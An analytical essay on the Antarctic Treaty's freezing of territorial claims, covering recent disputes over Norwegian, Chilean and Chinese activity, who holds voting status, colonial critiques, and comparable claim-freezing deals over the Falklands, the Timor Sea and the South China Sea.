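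In a June 2015 white paper on Antarctica, the Norwegian government stated that Norwegian authorities had not opposed any interpretation of the claim as "extending all the way to, and including the pole itself". The government presented this as what the claim had always meant, and wrote that the 1939 wording was never intended to make much practical difference. Some press reports and reference works described the statement as an expansion of the claim.

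The decree's text partly supports the government, since "the land inland from this shore" has no stated limit. But the white paper also quotes the government telling parliament in 1939 that its purpose was to take possession of land "which no one other than Norwegians has studied and mapped". That description does not fit the Pole. Roald Amundsen reached it first, in December 1911, but Robert Scott's British party arrived a month later, and Amundsen had come from the other side of the continent.

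Official maps are the main evidence that Norway has enlarged its claim. Thompson (2019), in *Border Drift*, compared maps used by the Norwegian government and the public broadcaster and found that the claim had grown from a mainly coastal strip to a full sector. *Antarctic Claims* notes that earlier official maps showed the southern border fading into the interior, while the map in the 2015 white paper showed a firm claim as far south as possible. Thompson concludes that Norway disregarded the spirit of Article IV but did not formally breach the treaty, because it never officially annexed more land.

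Thompson's conclusion is fair, and the legal stakes are small. If the claim always reached the Pole, nothing changed in 2015. If it did not, other parties can ignore the extension, because Article IV forbids it. The episode matters more because it shows that Article IV bans the enlargement of claims without listing or mapping them as they stood in 1961. When a claimant left its boundary vague, other governments have no agreed line from which to measure growth. Thompson adds that the other claimants have never challenged the southern limit of Queen Maud Land.

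### An ambassador's remark and a minister's answer

At an online event held by a Chilean foundation on 6 October 2026, Brandon Judd, the American ambassador to Chile, took a question about the future of the Antarctic system, the possible review in 2048 and the American role in debates over sovereignty. *Judd admite que el continente blanco está fuera de su jurisdicción* (Buitrago, 2026) reports that he first said Antarctica was outside his jurisdiction. He then said that under the treaty system no territory there belongs to any one country, and so "there is no Antarctica that belongs to Chile". According to Puranoticia's *Embajador de EE.UU. vuelve a generar controversia* (2026), he added that the treaty system exists because Chile and Argentina claim some of the same land.

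Judd's conclusion was close to established American policy, but his reason for it was wrong. CNN Chile's *Gobierno responde a embajador Judd y descarta presiones sobre soberanía chilena* stated more accurately that the treaty preserves earlier claims without obliging other countries to recognise them.

The remark at first went unnoticed because Judd caused another controversy the next day by suggesting that American help in protecting Chile's rights in the Strait of Magellan would depend on Chile's cooperation with Washington. T13's *Embajador Judd asegura que no hay territorio antártico que pertenezca a Chile* (2026) then reported criticism of both statements and calls for the government to act. The foreign minister, Francisco Pérez Mackenna, answered that Chile's sovereignty was "perfectly defined" and established by treaties. If he meant Antarctica as well as the strait, he, like Judd,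 overstated what the Antarctic Treaty says, though in Chile's favour. The vice-president of the Senate, Iván Moreira, wanted President José Antonio Kast to call Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, and warned of a "bad precedent", according to CNN Chile's *Ya no da para más* (2026).

The government was calmer. The interior minister, Claudio Alvarado, dismissed the ambassador's statements as "media noise" and said the foreign ministry was talking to him about them. Article IV made this restraint easier because it meant that an ambassador's opinion in a webinar could not weaken Chile's claim, and the government had to satisfy only its own public.

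The British government faced a similar question a few days later, when Ben Obese-Jecty, a Conservative member of parliament, asked how the overlap between the British and Argentine claims affected relations with Argentina. Uma Kumaran replied for the Foreign Office on 19 October that all territorial claims in Antarctica "are held in abeyance by the Antarctic Treaty", according to UK Parliament's *Argentina* (2026). She neither asserted the British claim nor criticised the Argentine one. Her answer did not weaken Britain's claim, because Article IV preserves a claim whether or not a minister repeats it.

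### China's stations

China has no territorial claim in Antarctica, and the treaty bars it from making one while it remains a party, but it is building faster than the claimants. The German Marshall Fund's *Polar Apposites* reports that China had two year-round stations and two summer-only ones in 2020, and projects six year-round stations by the end of 2027. China had five stations in total in early 2024, so reaching six year-round stations would require building at least one more and keeping crews at the summer-only ones through the winter.

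The main worry abroad is that equipment installed for research can also serve military purposes (dual use). The Soufan Center (2026) lists satellite ground systems, monitoring of radio and space weather, and possibly signals interception among the continent's uses. An Australian navy paper, the Sea Power Centre's *Russia and China in Antarctica and the Southern Ocean*, puts suspected dual-purpose activity first among the long-term problems there. The newest Chinese station is in the sector New Zealand claims. Eurasia Review's *China's Forays Into Antarctic Region Amid Growing Western Concerns* reports that China may be able to use the station to intercept signals from Australia and New Zealand and track rockets launched from both countries.

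Wang Wenbin, a spokesperson for the Chinese foreign ministry, called such concerns "unnecessary" and said that China had always followed the treaty. China also pointed out that American inspectors had visited the site in February 2020, but the station opened four years later, so their visit is weak reassurance about the finished station. The equipment is not unusual, though, since Norway and the United States also run ground stations in Antarctica because satellites in polar orbit pass close to the Pole on every circuit.

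Jiang, in *China's Antarctic ambitions*, argues that Australian fears of Chinese territorial claims, militarisation and mining are overstated. Jiang expects China to pursue its interests through the treaty's meetings, and traces the real friction to China putting access to resources ahead of environmental protection. The known facts fit this reading better than they fit a plan to take land. A satellite antenna works equally well whoever owns the ground, and a station helps a country keep its vote. OSW likewise names rivalry with the United States in space as a main motive, and says China's Antarctic facilities play an important part in it. Still, if the treaty ended, China would have people and buildings in several sectors, whether or not it had planned for that.

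### Marine reserves and the Hiroshima meeting

Jiang's point about resources applies most clearly to the sea. In 2020 the CCAMLR commission failed to agree on reserves that could have protected more than 3.2 million square kilometres of ocean (The China Project, *The growing cloud of China in Antarctica*, 2020). Nine days of negotiation in Hobart in October 2024 also ended without result (von der Stein, *Antarctica*, 2024). China and Russia have cast most of the vetoes.

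China eventually accepted a reserve in the Ross Sea, which it had at first opposed because of a disagreement over whether to allow fishing there. According to a Lowy Institute article, this may not have been much of a concession, because almost nobody had caught krill in the Ross Sea since 1999 and commercial krill fishing takes place on the other side of the continent.

Fishing is the most obvious reason for the vetoes, but territorial claims may also play some part. Australia and France have sponsored the proposed reserves off East Antarctica, Argentina and Chile have sponsored the one off the Antarctic Peninsula, and Norway has sponsored one off Queen Maud Land. Each of these governments claims the nearest coast. Under the fisheries convention, a reserve cannot strengthen a claim, but a country that rejects the claim may dislike the claimant taking the lead in managing the waters.

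The Consultative Parties met in Hiroshima for eleven days in May 2026. Besides disagreeing over emperor penguins, they failed to agree on a framework for tourism, although some 120,000 tourists had travelled to Antarctica in the 2024–25 season. They also approved none of the pending applications for voting status. Ukraine demanded that Russia release a Ukrainian scientist it had detained, and Russia rejected the complaint. Russia argued that cooperation was a binding legal duty and suggested that parties report restrictions that could hamper work in Antarctica. These details come from The Strategist's opinion article *Amid discord and disagreement, the Antarctic Treaty System is failing* (2026), which describes the Russian proposal as an attempt to expose double standards.

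The meeting also produced some agreement. The parties adopted a resolution encouraging more exchange of information, though The Strategist says it only restates duties they already had. *Entre consensos mínimos y tensiones globales* (Rigoz, 2026) credits the meeting with some progress on conservation and scientific cooperation, but also describes growing difficulty in reaching consensus. *Antarctica’s ‘Ice Curtain’ actually cracks as secretive Treaty meeting minutes released* (Walters, 2026) reports that the minutes appeared in less than a month, possibly a record, after pressure from Australia, the Netherlands and South Korea. Spain proposed a jointly run international station, which would do little to support any one country's claim, unlike nearly everything else that governments build in Antarctica.

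The Strategist supports its verdict with a count of working papers, the documents in which Consultative Parties propose decisions.

| Country | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| United States | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Russia | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| China | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The numbers are too small to support the article's conclusion that China and Russia have clearly reduced their engagement. China's count fell by only one paper, and the United States went from four papers to none and back to four within two years. Russia's steady fall is more suggestive, but three years of data are not enough to distinguish a trend from chance.

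None of the failures in Hiroshima concerned territorial claims, but they could still affect the freeze indirectly. Governments put up with Article IV's limits partly because the treaty gives them a say over the whole continent, and that say is worth less if the meetings decide little. A government that expected the treaty to become useless would have more reason to prepare for its end.

### Theatre or preparation?

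The claimants may be making harmless gestures to please their voters, or they may be slowly preparing to compete for land, which would weaken the freeze by making it easier to imagine the freeze ending.

One argument for seeing these acts as theatre is that governments perform them for voters at home. In 1948, Chile's foreign minister warned that public opinion would not let the government abandon its claim, and Chilean governments still act as if that were true. In 2022, for example, the president celebrated Chile's seabed submission at home while his diplomats asked for no action on it. Such gestures may even protect the freeze, because a government that can show voters a school and a map is under less pressure to do something its rivals would have to respond to.

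History and the practical value of stations both support the view that states are preparing for a future dispute over sovereignty. Norwegian officials in the 1940s openly treated research as a way to strengthen a claim, and a 1996 US government report linked the American year-round presence in Antarctica to the country's position on sovereignty. Symbolic acts can also have a lasting effect. Argentine children who grow up with the official map learn that the sector Argentina claims is part of their country, and as voters they may make any future compromise harder for their leaders.

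Better evidence would come from what governments do when few voters are watching. If they are performing for voters, they should spend mostly on visible things, such as presidential visits and settlements with families, especially around elections. If they are preparing for the freeze to end, they should also pay for unglamorous things that research does not need, such as spare fuel depots, oversized runways or winter crews at sites with little scientific output. They would probably build at the few good landing places and along the edges of disputed areas, and build faster as 2048 approached or as treaty meetings became less cooperative.

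A budget cut would be another test. If a claimant closed a station on disputed land to save money and no rival tried to take over the site, that would show that neither side thought leaving put the claim at much risk. If a rival moved in quickly, that would suggest the opposite. Internal records would be the most direct evidence, but historians had to wait decades for the American and Norwegian files from the 1940s and 1950s.

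On present evidence, the births, stamps, place names and official maps seem to be mostly for show. They add little to a claim even if the treaty ends, and in more than sixty years they have not led to another armed clash. The stations are harder to judge because a government would build much the same station whether it wanted research, a vote at treaty meetings, satellite data or a head start if the freeze ends.

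## Who was left out, and does a freeze favour those already inside?

The twelve states that signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959 have a permanent vote at its meetings, however little research they do. Other countries need a research programme to win a vote. Belgium, one of the twelve, kept its vote even though it closed its only Antarctic station in 1967 and did not open another until 2009.

### Who gets a vote

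Any member of the United Nations may join the treaty without asking permission, but only Consultative Parties can vote. *The 2026 Deadlock Over Consultative Status Under the Antarctic Treaty* (Ferrada, 2026) lists three conditions for becoming one. The country must do substantial scientific research in Antarctica, it must have accepted the 1991 environmental protocol, and every existing Consultative Party must agree to admit it. Seventeen countries have met these conditions. They may vote only while they keep up their research, though none has ever lost its vote.

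| Group | States | Position on territory | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 7 | Claim preserved | Permanent |
| United States and Russia | 2 | Basis of claim preserved | Permanent |
| Belgium, Japan and South Africa | 3 | May reject all claims but not make one | Permanent |
| Later voting members | 17 | May not make a new claim | While they do substantial research |
| Other parties | 29 | May not make a new claim | None |
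| UN members outside the treaty | 135 | Not bound by the treaty | None |

The 29 parties without a vote may attend the meetings, but only 15 of them came to Hiroshima in May 2026, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan.

The treaty does not define how much research is substantial, but it gives two examples, a station and an expedition. Ferrada finds that the voting members now also consider whether an applicant has a stable national programme, its own logistics, visible publications and a record of working with other countries. None of these is a legal requirement, but most cost money. Padden (2022), in *Does Space Law Prevent Patterns of Antarctic Imperialism in Outer Space?*, reports the scholar Sanjay Chaturvedi's argument that a system built around science disadvantages non-Western states with less scientific capacity.

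Poland's case shows how much the original date mattered. The country took over a Soviet station in January 1959, a few weeks after the International Geophysical Year ended, and so was not among the eleven countries the United States had invited to negotiate. Poland joined the treaty as soon as it took effect in 1961 but did not get a vote until 1977.

### Why recent applicants failed

No country has gained a vote since the Czech Republic in 2014. Belarus applied for one in 2019 and Canada in 2021. Belarus then supported Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Ukraine has a vote, so it could keep Belarus out. Russia and China questioned whether Canada did enough Antarctic research. Ferrada explains that the two applications were legally separate, but opposition to one made opposition to the other more likely.

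The official report of the 2024 meeting in Kochi, India, cited "current political circumstances" as a reason for the lack of agreement on Belarus. Shibata (2024) notes that Ukraine tried to find a legal basis for this in Article X, in which the parties promise to make appropriate efforts to prevent activity that violates the treaty's principles. Parties at the meeting also disagreed about what to count as research. One view put more weight on work done in Antarctica and government logistics, while guidelines from 2017 gave weight to results such as scientific papers. The choice affects how hard it is for a country to gain a vote, since it can publish good papers by sending its scientists to another country's station.

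The applications from Canada, Belarus and Türkiye all failed in Hiroshima, although Japan had asked the parties to judge each one on its merits. Russia objected that Canada had no dedicated Antarctic infrastructure or fully developed national programme. Belarus faced doubts about how accessible its research was and how much it cooperated with countries other than Russia. Türkiye had strong support but not consensus. The parties postponed Colombia's request for procedural reasons. All four countries are expected to get another hearing in Incheon, South Korea, in May 2027.

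Ferrada concludes that the legal criteria remain intact, but that deciding by consensus lets governments apply them politically. India's case suggests that this is not new, and that politics once helped applicants.

### India and Malaysia go to the United Nations

In February 1956, more than three years before the treaty, India asked the UN General Assembly to discuss Antarctica. It wanted the continent reserved for peaceful purposes and was worried about nuclear tests there. Padden adds that India did not want established powers to extract resources from Antarctica as they had elsewhere. Britain and its Commonwealth allies opposed the request. So did Argentina and Chile, which condemned British colonialism in the region but regarded their own sectors as national territory. India withdrew the item before the Assembly could debate it. It tried again and withdrew again in July 1958, two months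 after the United States had invited eleven countries to negotiate a treaty. India was not invited because it had not worked in Antarctica during the Geophysical Year.

The question returned to the UN when Antarctic minerals began to look valuable. In 1982 the Consultative Parties started negotiating rules for mining. That year, the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea declared the deep seabed the common heritage of mankind. Under this principle, no state may own the area. An international authority controls mining there and shares out the benefits, and every member state has a seat in it.

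Mahathir Mohamad, the Malaysian prime minister, called the Antarctic Treaty system colonialist in 1982. Mancilla quotes his proposal to the UN General Assembly that the continent become "the common heritage of all the nations of this planet". This would have ended the seven territorial claims instead of suspending them, and taken decisions away from the treaty's Consultative Parties.

In 1983 Malaysia, with Antigua and Barbuda, put Antarctica on the UN General Assembly's agenda. The Assembly first agreed without a vote to ask the Secretary-General for a study. From 1985 it passed resolutions asking for information about the minerals talks and for apartheid South Africa to be excluded from the treaty's meetings. Most treaty members refused to take part in the votes in protest. They argued that the treaty was open to every UN member and had kept the peace, and that replacing it could revive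 the territorial dispute.

They also made concessions. In 1983 they let parties without a vote attend their regular meetings for the first time, and they admitted some large developing countries as voting members. According to the Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty's *Parties*, India joined the treaty on 19 August 1983 and gained a vote 24 days later. It had not yet built its first station. Brazil, a party since 1975, gained its vote on the same day, also without a station. China joined in June 1983 and had a vote by October 1985. Canada joined in 1988 and is still waiting for a vote, partly because it lacks infrastructure that India and Brazil also lacked when they gained theirs.

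Padden writes that India came under pressure to drop its call to decolonise Antarctica when it was invited to join the voting members in 1983. This conflates two events, since India had withdrawn its own UN proposals 25 years earlier. But its admission did deprive Malaysia of a natural ally. Of the seventeen countries that gained votes after the original members, two did so before 1983, twelve between 1983 and 1990, and only three since.

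The Malaysian campaign probably explains part of this, but it cannot explain all of it. The twelve included Italy, Spain, Sweden and Finland, which had not led the opposition, and the minerals talks gave any country with polar ambitions a reason to want a vote. The later slowdown may also mean only that most countries willing to pay for polar research were already in.

The campaign then lost its two main grievances. The mining ban of 1991 left no mineral revenue to share, and apartheid ended in 1994. That year the Assembly went back to adopting its Antarctic resolution without a vote, and in 2005 it stopped setting a date for the next discussion. Malaysia, which joined the treaty on 31 October 2011, does its own Antarctic research but has no vote at treaty meetings.

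### A reward for empire

Malaysia's practical complaints faded, but its objection of principle did not depend on minerals or apartheid. Dodds and Collis point out in *Post-colonial Antarctica* that five of the seven claims rest on discovery and occupation, the legal process Britain had used to acquire Australia. The other two rely partly on inheritance from the Spanish Empire. When governments made these claims, most of Africa and much of Asia were under colonial rule and could not have made their own. Many of these countries were still colonies when Article IV barred new claims. An essay in IPS Journal describes them as "never invited to the table". South Africa, then ruled by its white minority, was the only African signatory and is still the only African party.

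Padden reports the critics' charge that the treaty rewarded colonialism by freezing the claims instead of removing them. Dodds and Collis argue that Antarctic colonialism is different because the continent had no inhabitants, but no less colonial. The absence of inhabitants does remove the worst wrong of colonialism, which was taking land and self-government from people who already had them. The narrower complaint that remains is that a few states took an opportunity when the rest were unable to compete for it, then agreed among themselves to close it to everyone else.

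Article IV can reward claimants, even though it leaves every party free to reject their claims, because a preserved claim can become valuable when governments negotiate something new. The 1988 minerals convention, for example, reserved seats on its mining committees for claimants and for the two superpowers. Malaysia could have rejected all seven claims without gaining a comparable right to a seat. The convention never took effect, but it is the best evidence that a freeze can favour the states whose claims it preserves.

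Shirley Scott, a professor of international law in Australia, directs the charge of imperialism at a different country, the United States. In *Ingenious and innocuous?* (2011), she reads Article IV itself as a form of imperialism, and Padden quotes her remark that the American era has been "characterized by a distinction between formal and effective sovereignty". On this reading, the United States did not need to own Antarctica because Article IV gave it access to the whole continent, including the sectors claimed by its allies, and it could run a station at the South Pole without governing any territory.

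Scott's later essay for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, *Is Australia an Antarctic Colonial Power?*, uses this argument to defend the claimants. Australia, she writes, limited its own legitimate power for the common good, so it was an object of Antarctic colonialism rather than a coloniser. She adds that courts judge title by the law in force when a state acquired the land, and that the International Court of Justice has recently applied the old law of acquisition to disputes involving Malaysia. The example is awkward for Malaysia, which won the islands of Ligitan and Sipadan from Indonesia in 2002 largely on evidence of British colonial administration, including rules on collecting turtle eggs. But showing that the old rules remain law doesn't answer Mahathir's complaint that they were unjust.

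Whether Article IV was a reward or a sacrifice for the claimants depends on whether their claims were valid before the treaty. If Australia owned its sector, it gave up a great deal by letting everyone in. If nobody owned any of Antarctica, Australia gave up nothing and kept a claim it should never have had. The treaty leaves ownership unresolved, so we can't use it to settle whether the freeze was fair. Countries without claims are better off under the treaty than if the seven claimants had divided the continent and shut them out, but worse off than if Antarctica belonged to everyone.

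### Would a wider forum have produced a treaty?

Defenders of the treaty answer that there would have been no treaty if every country had taken part. The history before 1959 partly supports them. Most claimants had refused the American plan of 1948, which involved only eight powers, and the twelve states that negotiated a decade later struggled to agree on a draft. Argentina and Chile had opposed even a debate at the United Nations, so they were unlikely to accept a treaty negotiated there. A long delay would also have given governments time to build more stations to support their claims.

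The law of the sea is a rough comparison. More than 150 states negotiated for nine years, and the United States refused to sign the resulting treaty because of its rules on seabed mining. A wider forum could therefore produce a treaty, but slowly and without a leading power. An Antarctic treaty without the United States, or without the claimants, would have had little effect on the dispute it was meant to calm.

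This is a good reason for negotiating with twelve states in 1959, but a much weaker one for giving those twelve permanent votes 67 years later, or for letting any one member keep out a country that does the required research. Defenders have other arguments for these powers. *An international hierarchy of science* (Yao 2021) quotes Brian Roberts, a British representative at the 1959 talks, who saw "some degree of international order evolve out of chaos" over his career. Scott rejects the idea that the voting members are an exclusive club that takes the spoils. She argues that they have restricted themselves and have not claimed a general right to impose their rules on outsiders, so outsiders are arguably the best placed to exploit Antarctica. But few outsiders could afford to, since a country too poor for a research programme is unlikely to pay for a polar fishing fleet or a mine.

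Defenders can also point to the population of the treaty's voting members. When the treaty had 54 parties, the Antarctican Society's *Membership growth in the Antarctic Treaty* calculated that these members had 55 per cent of the world's people. More than half of those people lived in China and India, neither of which had a vote before 1983. The figure is therefore better evidence of the value of admitting new members than of how representative the original twelve were.

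### Guardians instead of owners

Alejandra Mancilla, a philosopher at the University of Oslo, accepts much of the case for the treaty but wants to change who represents the continent. The publisher's description of her open-access book, *From Sovereignty to Guardianship* (Mancilla, 2026), presents Antarctica as under the "Joint Guardianship" of states that have put peace, science and protection ahead of exploitation. She proposes this as a model for places where two other systems have failed: permanent sovereignty over natural resources, which lets each state control the resources in its own territory, and the common heritage principle that Malaysia wanted. Her earlier article, *From Sovereignty to Guardianship in Ecoregions*, took the freezing of the seven claims as inspiration for governing ecosystems elsewhere.

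Mancilla argues that Antarctic governance depends too much on states and puts human interests first, but she is not asking for the UN to take over. Her conference summary, *Representing Planetary Nature* (2026), considers making Antarctica itself a political and legal subject, with representatives who take part in decisions. She acknowledges difficulties, such as how to choose the representatives and how to break the monopoly of states. The second may be harder, because under the present rules any of the 29 voting members could block the change. Her proposal also leaves the distribution of power among countries largely unchanged, so Malaysia, for example, would still have no vote.

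*The Frozen Continent and the Drowning Global South*, an essay by the Bangladeshi researcher Muhammad Irfan Sadik for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, proposes bringing Bangladesh, Kiribati, the Maldives, the Marshall Islands and Tuvalu into the core of decision-making, because melting Antarctic ice raises the seas that threaten them. None of the five belongs to the treaty today. They could join, but under the research test they would have no vote. Sadik would in effect give countries a say based on how Antarctica affects them rather than on what they can do there. He still keeps a central place for the seven claimants, as does the *IPS Journal* essay, which would make them the continent's first collective guardians. This suggests that it is hard to design a successor to the treaty without giving the original claimants a special role.

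A suspension of claims fixes the list of claimants on the day the parties sign it, so who benefits depends on the date. If governments suspended AI-related claims now, they would preserve the positions of the few states and companies that lead, and bar everyone else from acquiring similar ones.

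## Has the same formula worked in other disputes?

Between 1989 and 2006, governments used wording very close to Article IV in agreements on the Falkland Islands and Timor Sea disputes. China offered its neighbours a looser arrangement in the South China Sea. All three areas had oil, gas or fish within reach, whereas Antarctic minerals have never been accessible.

### The Falklands formula

The 1982 Falklands War killed 649 Argentine and 255 British military personnel and left Britain in control of the islands. By 1989 both governments wanted normal relations again, but Britain would not negotiate over sovereignty and Argentina would not drop its claim. Their delegations met in Madrid that October and agreed on a without-prejudice clause, so that neither the agreement nor any act carried out under it would affect either country's legal position.

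The clause, printed in the British and Argentine Governments' *Joint Statement of 19 October 1989*, has two parts, like Article IV. Under the first, nothing in the talks changes either country's position or amounts to recognition of the other's. The second covers only later acts done "as a consequence and in implementation of anything agreed to" in the talks. None of these acts may serve as a basis for "affirming, supporting, or denying" either position.

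That condition makes the Madrid formula much narrower than Article IV, which covers everything states do in Antarctica while the treaty is in force. An act around the Falklands that falls outside any joint agreement keeps whatever legal value it had before. The formula also does not forbid new or larger claims. On the day both sides announced it, Sir Crispin Tickell, the head of the British delegation, told reporters that Britain would widen the territorial sea around the islands from three nautical miles to twelve.

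Britain was much the stronger side. It governed the islands and continued to keep Argentine warships and aircraft out of a protection zone around them. The formula changed none of this, but it gave Argentina an assurance that discussing fish, flights or trade with Britain would not count as accepting British possession of the islands.

This modest bargain has lasted. The two countries restored consular relations at once and diplomatic relations in February 1990, when their delegations reaffirmed the formula in the *Joint Statement of 15 February 1990*. *Entendimientos bilaterales provisorios*, the Argentine foreign ministry's list of provisional understandings with Britain, includes agreements on fish conservation (1990), private flights (2001), mine clearance (2001 and 2007) and work by the Red Cross (2016).

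The dispute has continued alongside this cooperation. Argentina wrote its claim into its constitution in 1994, and in 2013, 99.8 per cent of the islanders who voted chose to remain a British territory. The formula lets the two governments cooperate while they disagree, but it does little to restrain what either does alone.

### Oil under the same formula

In 1995 Britain and Argentina applied the formula to oil. Their *Joint Declaration of 27 September 1995* repeated the Madrid clause and added that the declaration would not enlarge the disputed area. It set up a joint commission that could make recommendations only by mutual agreement. The governments would coordinate exploration in a special area south-west of the islands, in up to six blocks of 3,500 square kilometres each. They also promised not to obstruct oil development in the areas the declaration covered.

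Britain and Argentina disagreed about where cooperation applied. Britain thought joint arrangements applied to the special area, while the Falklands government could license the remaining waters around the islands by itself. Argentina thought cooperation extended to all the disputed waters. The two governments issued separate statements on the day of signing. Britain welcomed a Falklands licensing round due to start the next month. Argentina denied that signing the declaration meant accepting any right to hold such a round, and announced a law to charge the companies that took part. Britain said it would not accept the charges.

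Both sides can cite the text. It confines coordinated activity to the special blocks, which favours Britain, but it also requires the commission to promote exploration in waters "subject to a controversy on sovereignty and jurisdiction", which favours Argentina. MercoPress' *Argentina Repudiates Joint Declaration over Oil* (2007), an opinion piece from the islanders' side, makes the best case for the British view. It argues that the governments would have had no reason to mark out a smaller area for sharing if the whole disputed sea was to be shared.

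The disagreement also affected which acts the without-prejudice clause covered. If the declaration authorised the Falklands licences, as the opinion piece argues, then issuing them was arguably an act under the agreement and could not be used as evidence of ownership. On the Argentine view, the licences fell outside the agreement, so Britain might one day cite them as evidence that it governed those waters. Argentina therefore had a reason to protest against every licence, the kind of pressure that Article IV removed in Antarctica.

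At first, financial interests limited the disagreement. Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K., Argentina eye S. Atlantic tracts* (1996) reported that the special area, about half in Falklands waters and half in Argentine waters, was key to Argentina's decision to let the licensing round proceed. YPF, the former Argentine state oil company, bid in that round with British Gas but did not win a licence. Argentina did not interfere when companies drilled in 1998.

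In July 2000 the commission's eighth meeting ended with both sides acknowledging "divergent interpretations" of the declaration, according to MercoPress' *Oil in Troubled Waters* (2000). They agreed to take time to reflect. On 27 March 2007, the Argentine foreign minister, Jorge Taiana, ended the declaration with immediate effect. In his note, which Mayoral (2007) circulated at the United Nations in *Letter dated 28 March 2007 from the Permanent Representative of Argentina*, Taiana complained that Britain had kept acting alone in waters where the declaration required joint action, and had done nothing to help restart talks on sovereignty.

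The declaration formally lasted eleven and a half years but operated for less than five. No field was producing oil when it ended, so neither government lost any income. Argentina had hoped for a share of the business and a path to negotiations but got neither.

In 2016 the two governments reached an understanding that again left sovereignty aside and envisaged removing Argentine measures against companies that fished or drilled around the islands. Argentina ended it in 2023 and asked to reopen the question of sovereignty, as OnCuba News reported in *Argentina termina pacto de 2016 con Reino Unido sobre las Malvinas*.

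### A fifty-year freeze in the Timor Sea

When Timor-Leste became independent on 20 May 2002, it had no agreed sea boundary with Australia, and the seabed between them held large deposits of oil and gas. That day the two governments signed a provisional treaty that created a joint petroleum area and split its revenue, with 90 per cent going to Timor-Leste and 10 per cent to Australia. The area's main field, Bayu-Undan, began producing in 2004.

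The largest known deposit, Greater Sunrise, was harder to divide. The two governments treated 20.1 per cent of it as lying inside the joint area and attributed the rest to Australia. Timor-Leste's 90 per cent share of the joint area therefore gave it about 18 per cent of the whole field. In January 2006 Australia agreed to split the government revenue from Greater Sunrise equally, and in return the two countries set the boundary question aside for up to fifty years.

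Article 2 of the 2006 *Treaty Between Australia and the Democratic Republic of Timor-Leste* closely follows Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty. Nothing in the 2006 treaty renounced or recognised a claim, and neither party could rely on acts under it for "asserting, supporting, denying or furthering" its legal position. Article 4 of the 2006 treaty goes well beyond the Antarctic model. While the treaty was in force, neither country could press its boundary claim against the other by any means, take the matter to a court or raise it in an international organisation, and neither had to negotiate a permanent boundary.

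The ban on pressing claims applied to both countries, but an exception to it helped only Australia. Each country could continue its activities, and authorise new ones, wherever its own law had permitted seabed licensing on 19 May 2002, the day before Timor-Leste became independent. In letters attached to the treaty, the Australian foreign minister, Alexander Downer, noted that Australia had such laws for the area south of its old seabed boundary with Indonesia and outside the joint zone. His Timorese counterpart, José Ramos-Horta, confirmed that Timor-Leste had none.

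Australia could therefore keep developing the Laminaria, Corallina and Buffalo oilfields, just west of the joint area, while Timor-Leste had promised not to press any claim there. The without-prejudice clause might prevent the wells from strengthening Australia's legal case, but it could not restore the oil they extracted.

Australia had most of the other advantages too. It was far larger and richer than Timor-Leste, and it had led the international force that restored order there in 1999. Gas from Bayu-Undan went by pipeline to a plant in Darwin, so most of the benefits of processing it went to Australia. La'o Hamutuk (2018), a Timorese research organisation, points out that Australia had also withdrawn, shortly before Timorese independence, from the procedures through which Timor-Leste could have obtained a binding ruling on the boundary. Timor-Leste depended on petroleum, and in 2016 its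 petroleum fund supplied 82 per cent of the government's budget.

The treaty between Australia and Timor-Leste took effect on 23 February 2007. In April 2013 Timor-Leste began an arbitration to challenge its validity, alleging that Australia had spied on the Timorese side during the negotiations. That December Australian authorities seized documents from the Canberra office of one of Timor-Leste's lawyers. Timor-Leste challenged the seizure at the International Court of Justice, which ordered interim measures, and Australia later agreed to return the papers.

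In April 2016 Timor-Leste turned to compulsory conciliation, a procedure under the law of the sea that no country had used before. Five conciliators hear both sides and propose a solution, which neither side has to accept. Australia objected that the conciliators had no authority to hear the case, relying partly on the 2006 treaty's ban on proceedings. They rejected the objection in September.

Either country could end the treaty on three months' notice if nobody had approved a plan to develop the Greater Sunrise gas field within six years of the treaty taking effect. That deadline passed in February 2013 without an approved plan, because the governments and companies involved could not agree on where to process the gas. The spying allegations had destroyed Timorese trust in the treaty, and Timor-Leste gave notice on 10 January 2017. The treaty lapsed on 10 April, just over ten years into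 its fifty-year term.

The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Report and Recommendations of the Compulsory Conciliation Commission Between Timor-Leste and Australia* (2018) describes the 2006 treaty as "a symbolic barrier to progress" that kept both sides focused on the past. The conciliators also relied on without-prejudice rules, so that negotiators could explore compromises without harming their countries' legal positions. But they asked each side to prove its good faith by giving something up. Timor-Leste dropped two arbitrations, and Australia took an area that Timor-Leste claimed out of an offer of exploration rights.

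The two governments signed a permanent boundary treaty on 6 March 2018, and it took effect in August 2019. Timor-Leste's share of Greater Sunrise rose from half to 70 or 80 per cent, depending on whether the gas is processed in Timor-Leste or Australia. So the freeze had been a bad deal for the weaker country, at least compared with the settlement it obtained afterwards. But the settlement did not start gas production, and when the conciliators reported in May 2018, the parties still had no agreed plan for developing the field.

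Income sharing under the earlier arrangements worked throughout, even while Timor-Leste and Australia fought over the ban on pressing their claims. By early 2017 the Bayu-Undan field had brought Timor-Leste about $23.5 billion and Australia about $2.4 billion, close to the agreed nine-to-one split. The 2002 treaty was provisional, but the countries kept it in force for well over a decade, until the boundary replaced it.

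### China's offer to shelve disputes

In October 1978 Deng Xiaoping, then China's vice-premier, said in Tokyo that China and Japan could leave their dispute over the small Diaoyu or Senkaku islands to a wiser generation. The next year China proposed developing the resources around them jointly. In the 1980s Deng made a similar offer to the Philippines over the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, which China calls the Nansha.

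China's policy of setting aside disputes and pursuing joint development resembles the Antarctic freeze, but it asserts Chinese sovereignty. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Set aside dispute and pursue joint development* lists four elements, and the first is that "the sovereignty of the territories concerned belongs to China". The others are that discussion of sovereignty may wait, that the parties may develop the territory jointly, and that cooperation should prepare the way for an eventual solution. A government white paper printed in China Daily (2016) restated the policy in the same order.

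A state that accepted all four elements would concede the point it was supposed to set aside, which Article IV does not require any state to do. A neighbour could ignore the first element and still cooperate, but it would have no agreed text to rely on if China later treated its cooperation as consent.

The policy also did not strip new activity of legal value or limit what anyone could build. In March 1988, a clash with Chinese forces at Johnson South Reef in the Spratlys killed 64 Vietnamese. A month later, Deng repeated his offer to the Philippine president, Corazon Aquino. From late 2013, China, by far the strongest claimant, built artificial islands on seven of the reefs it held there.

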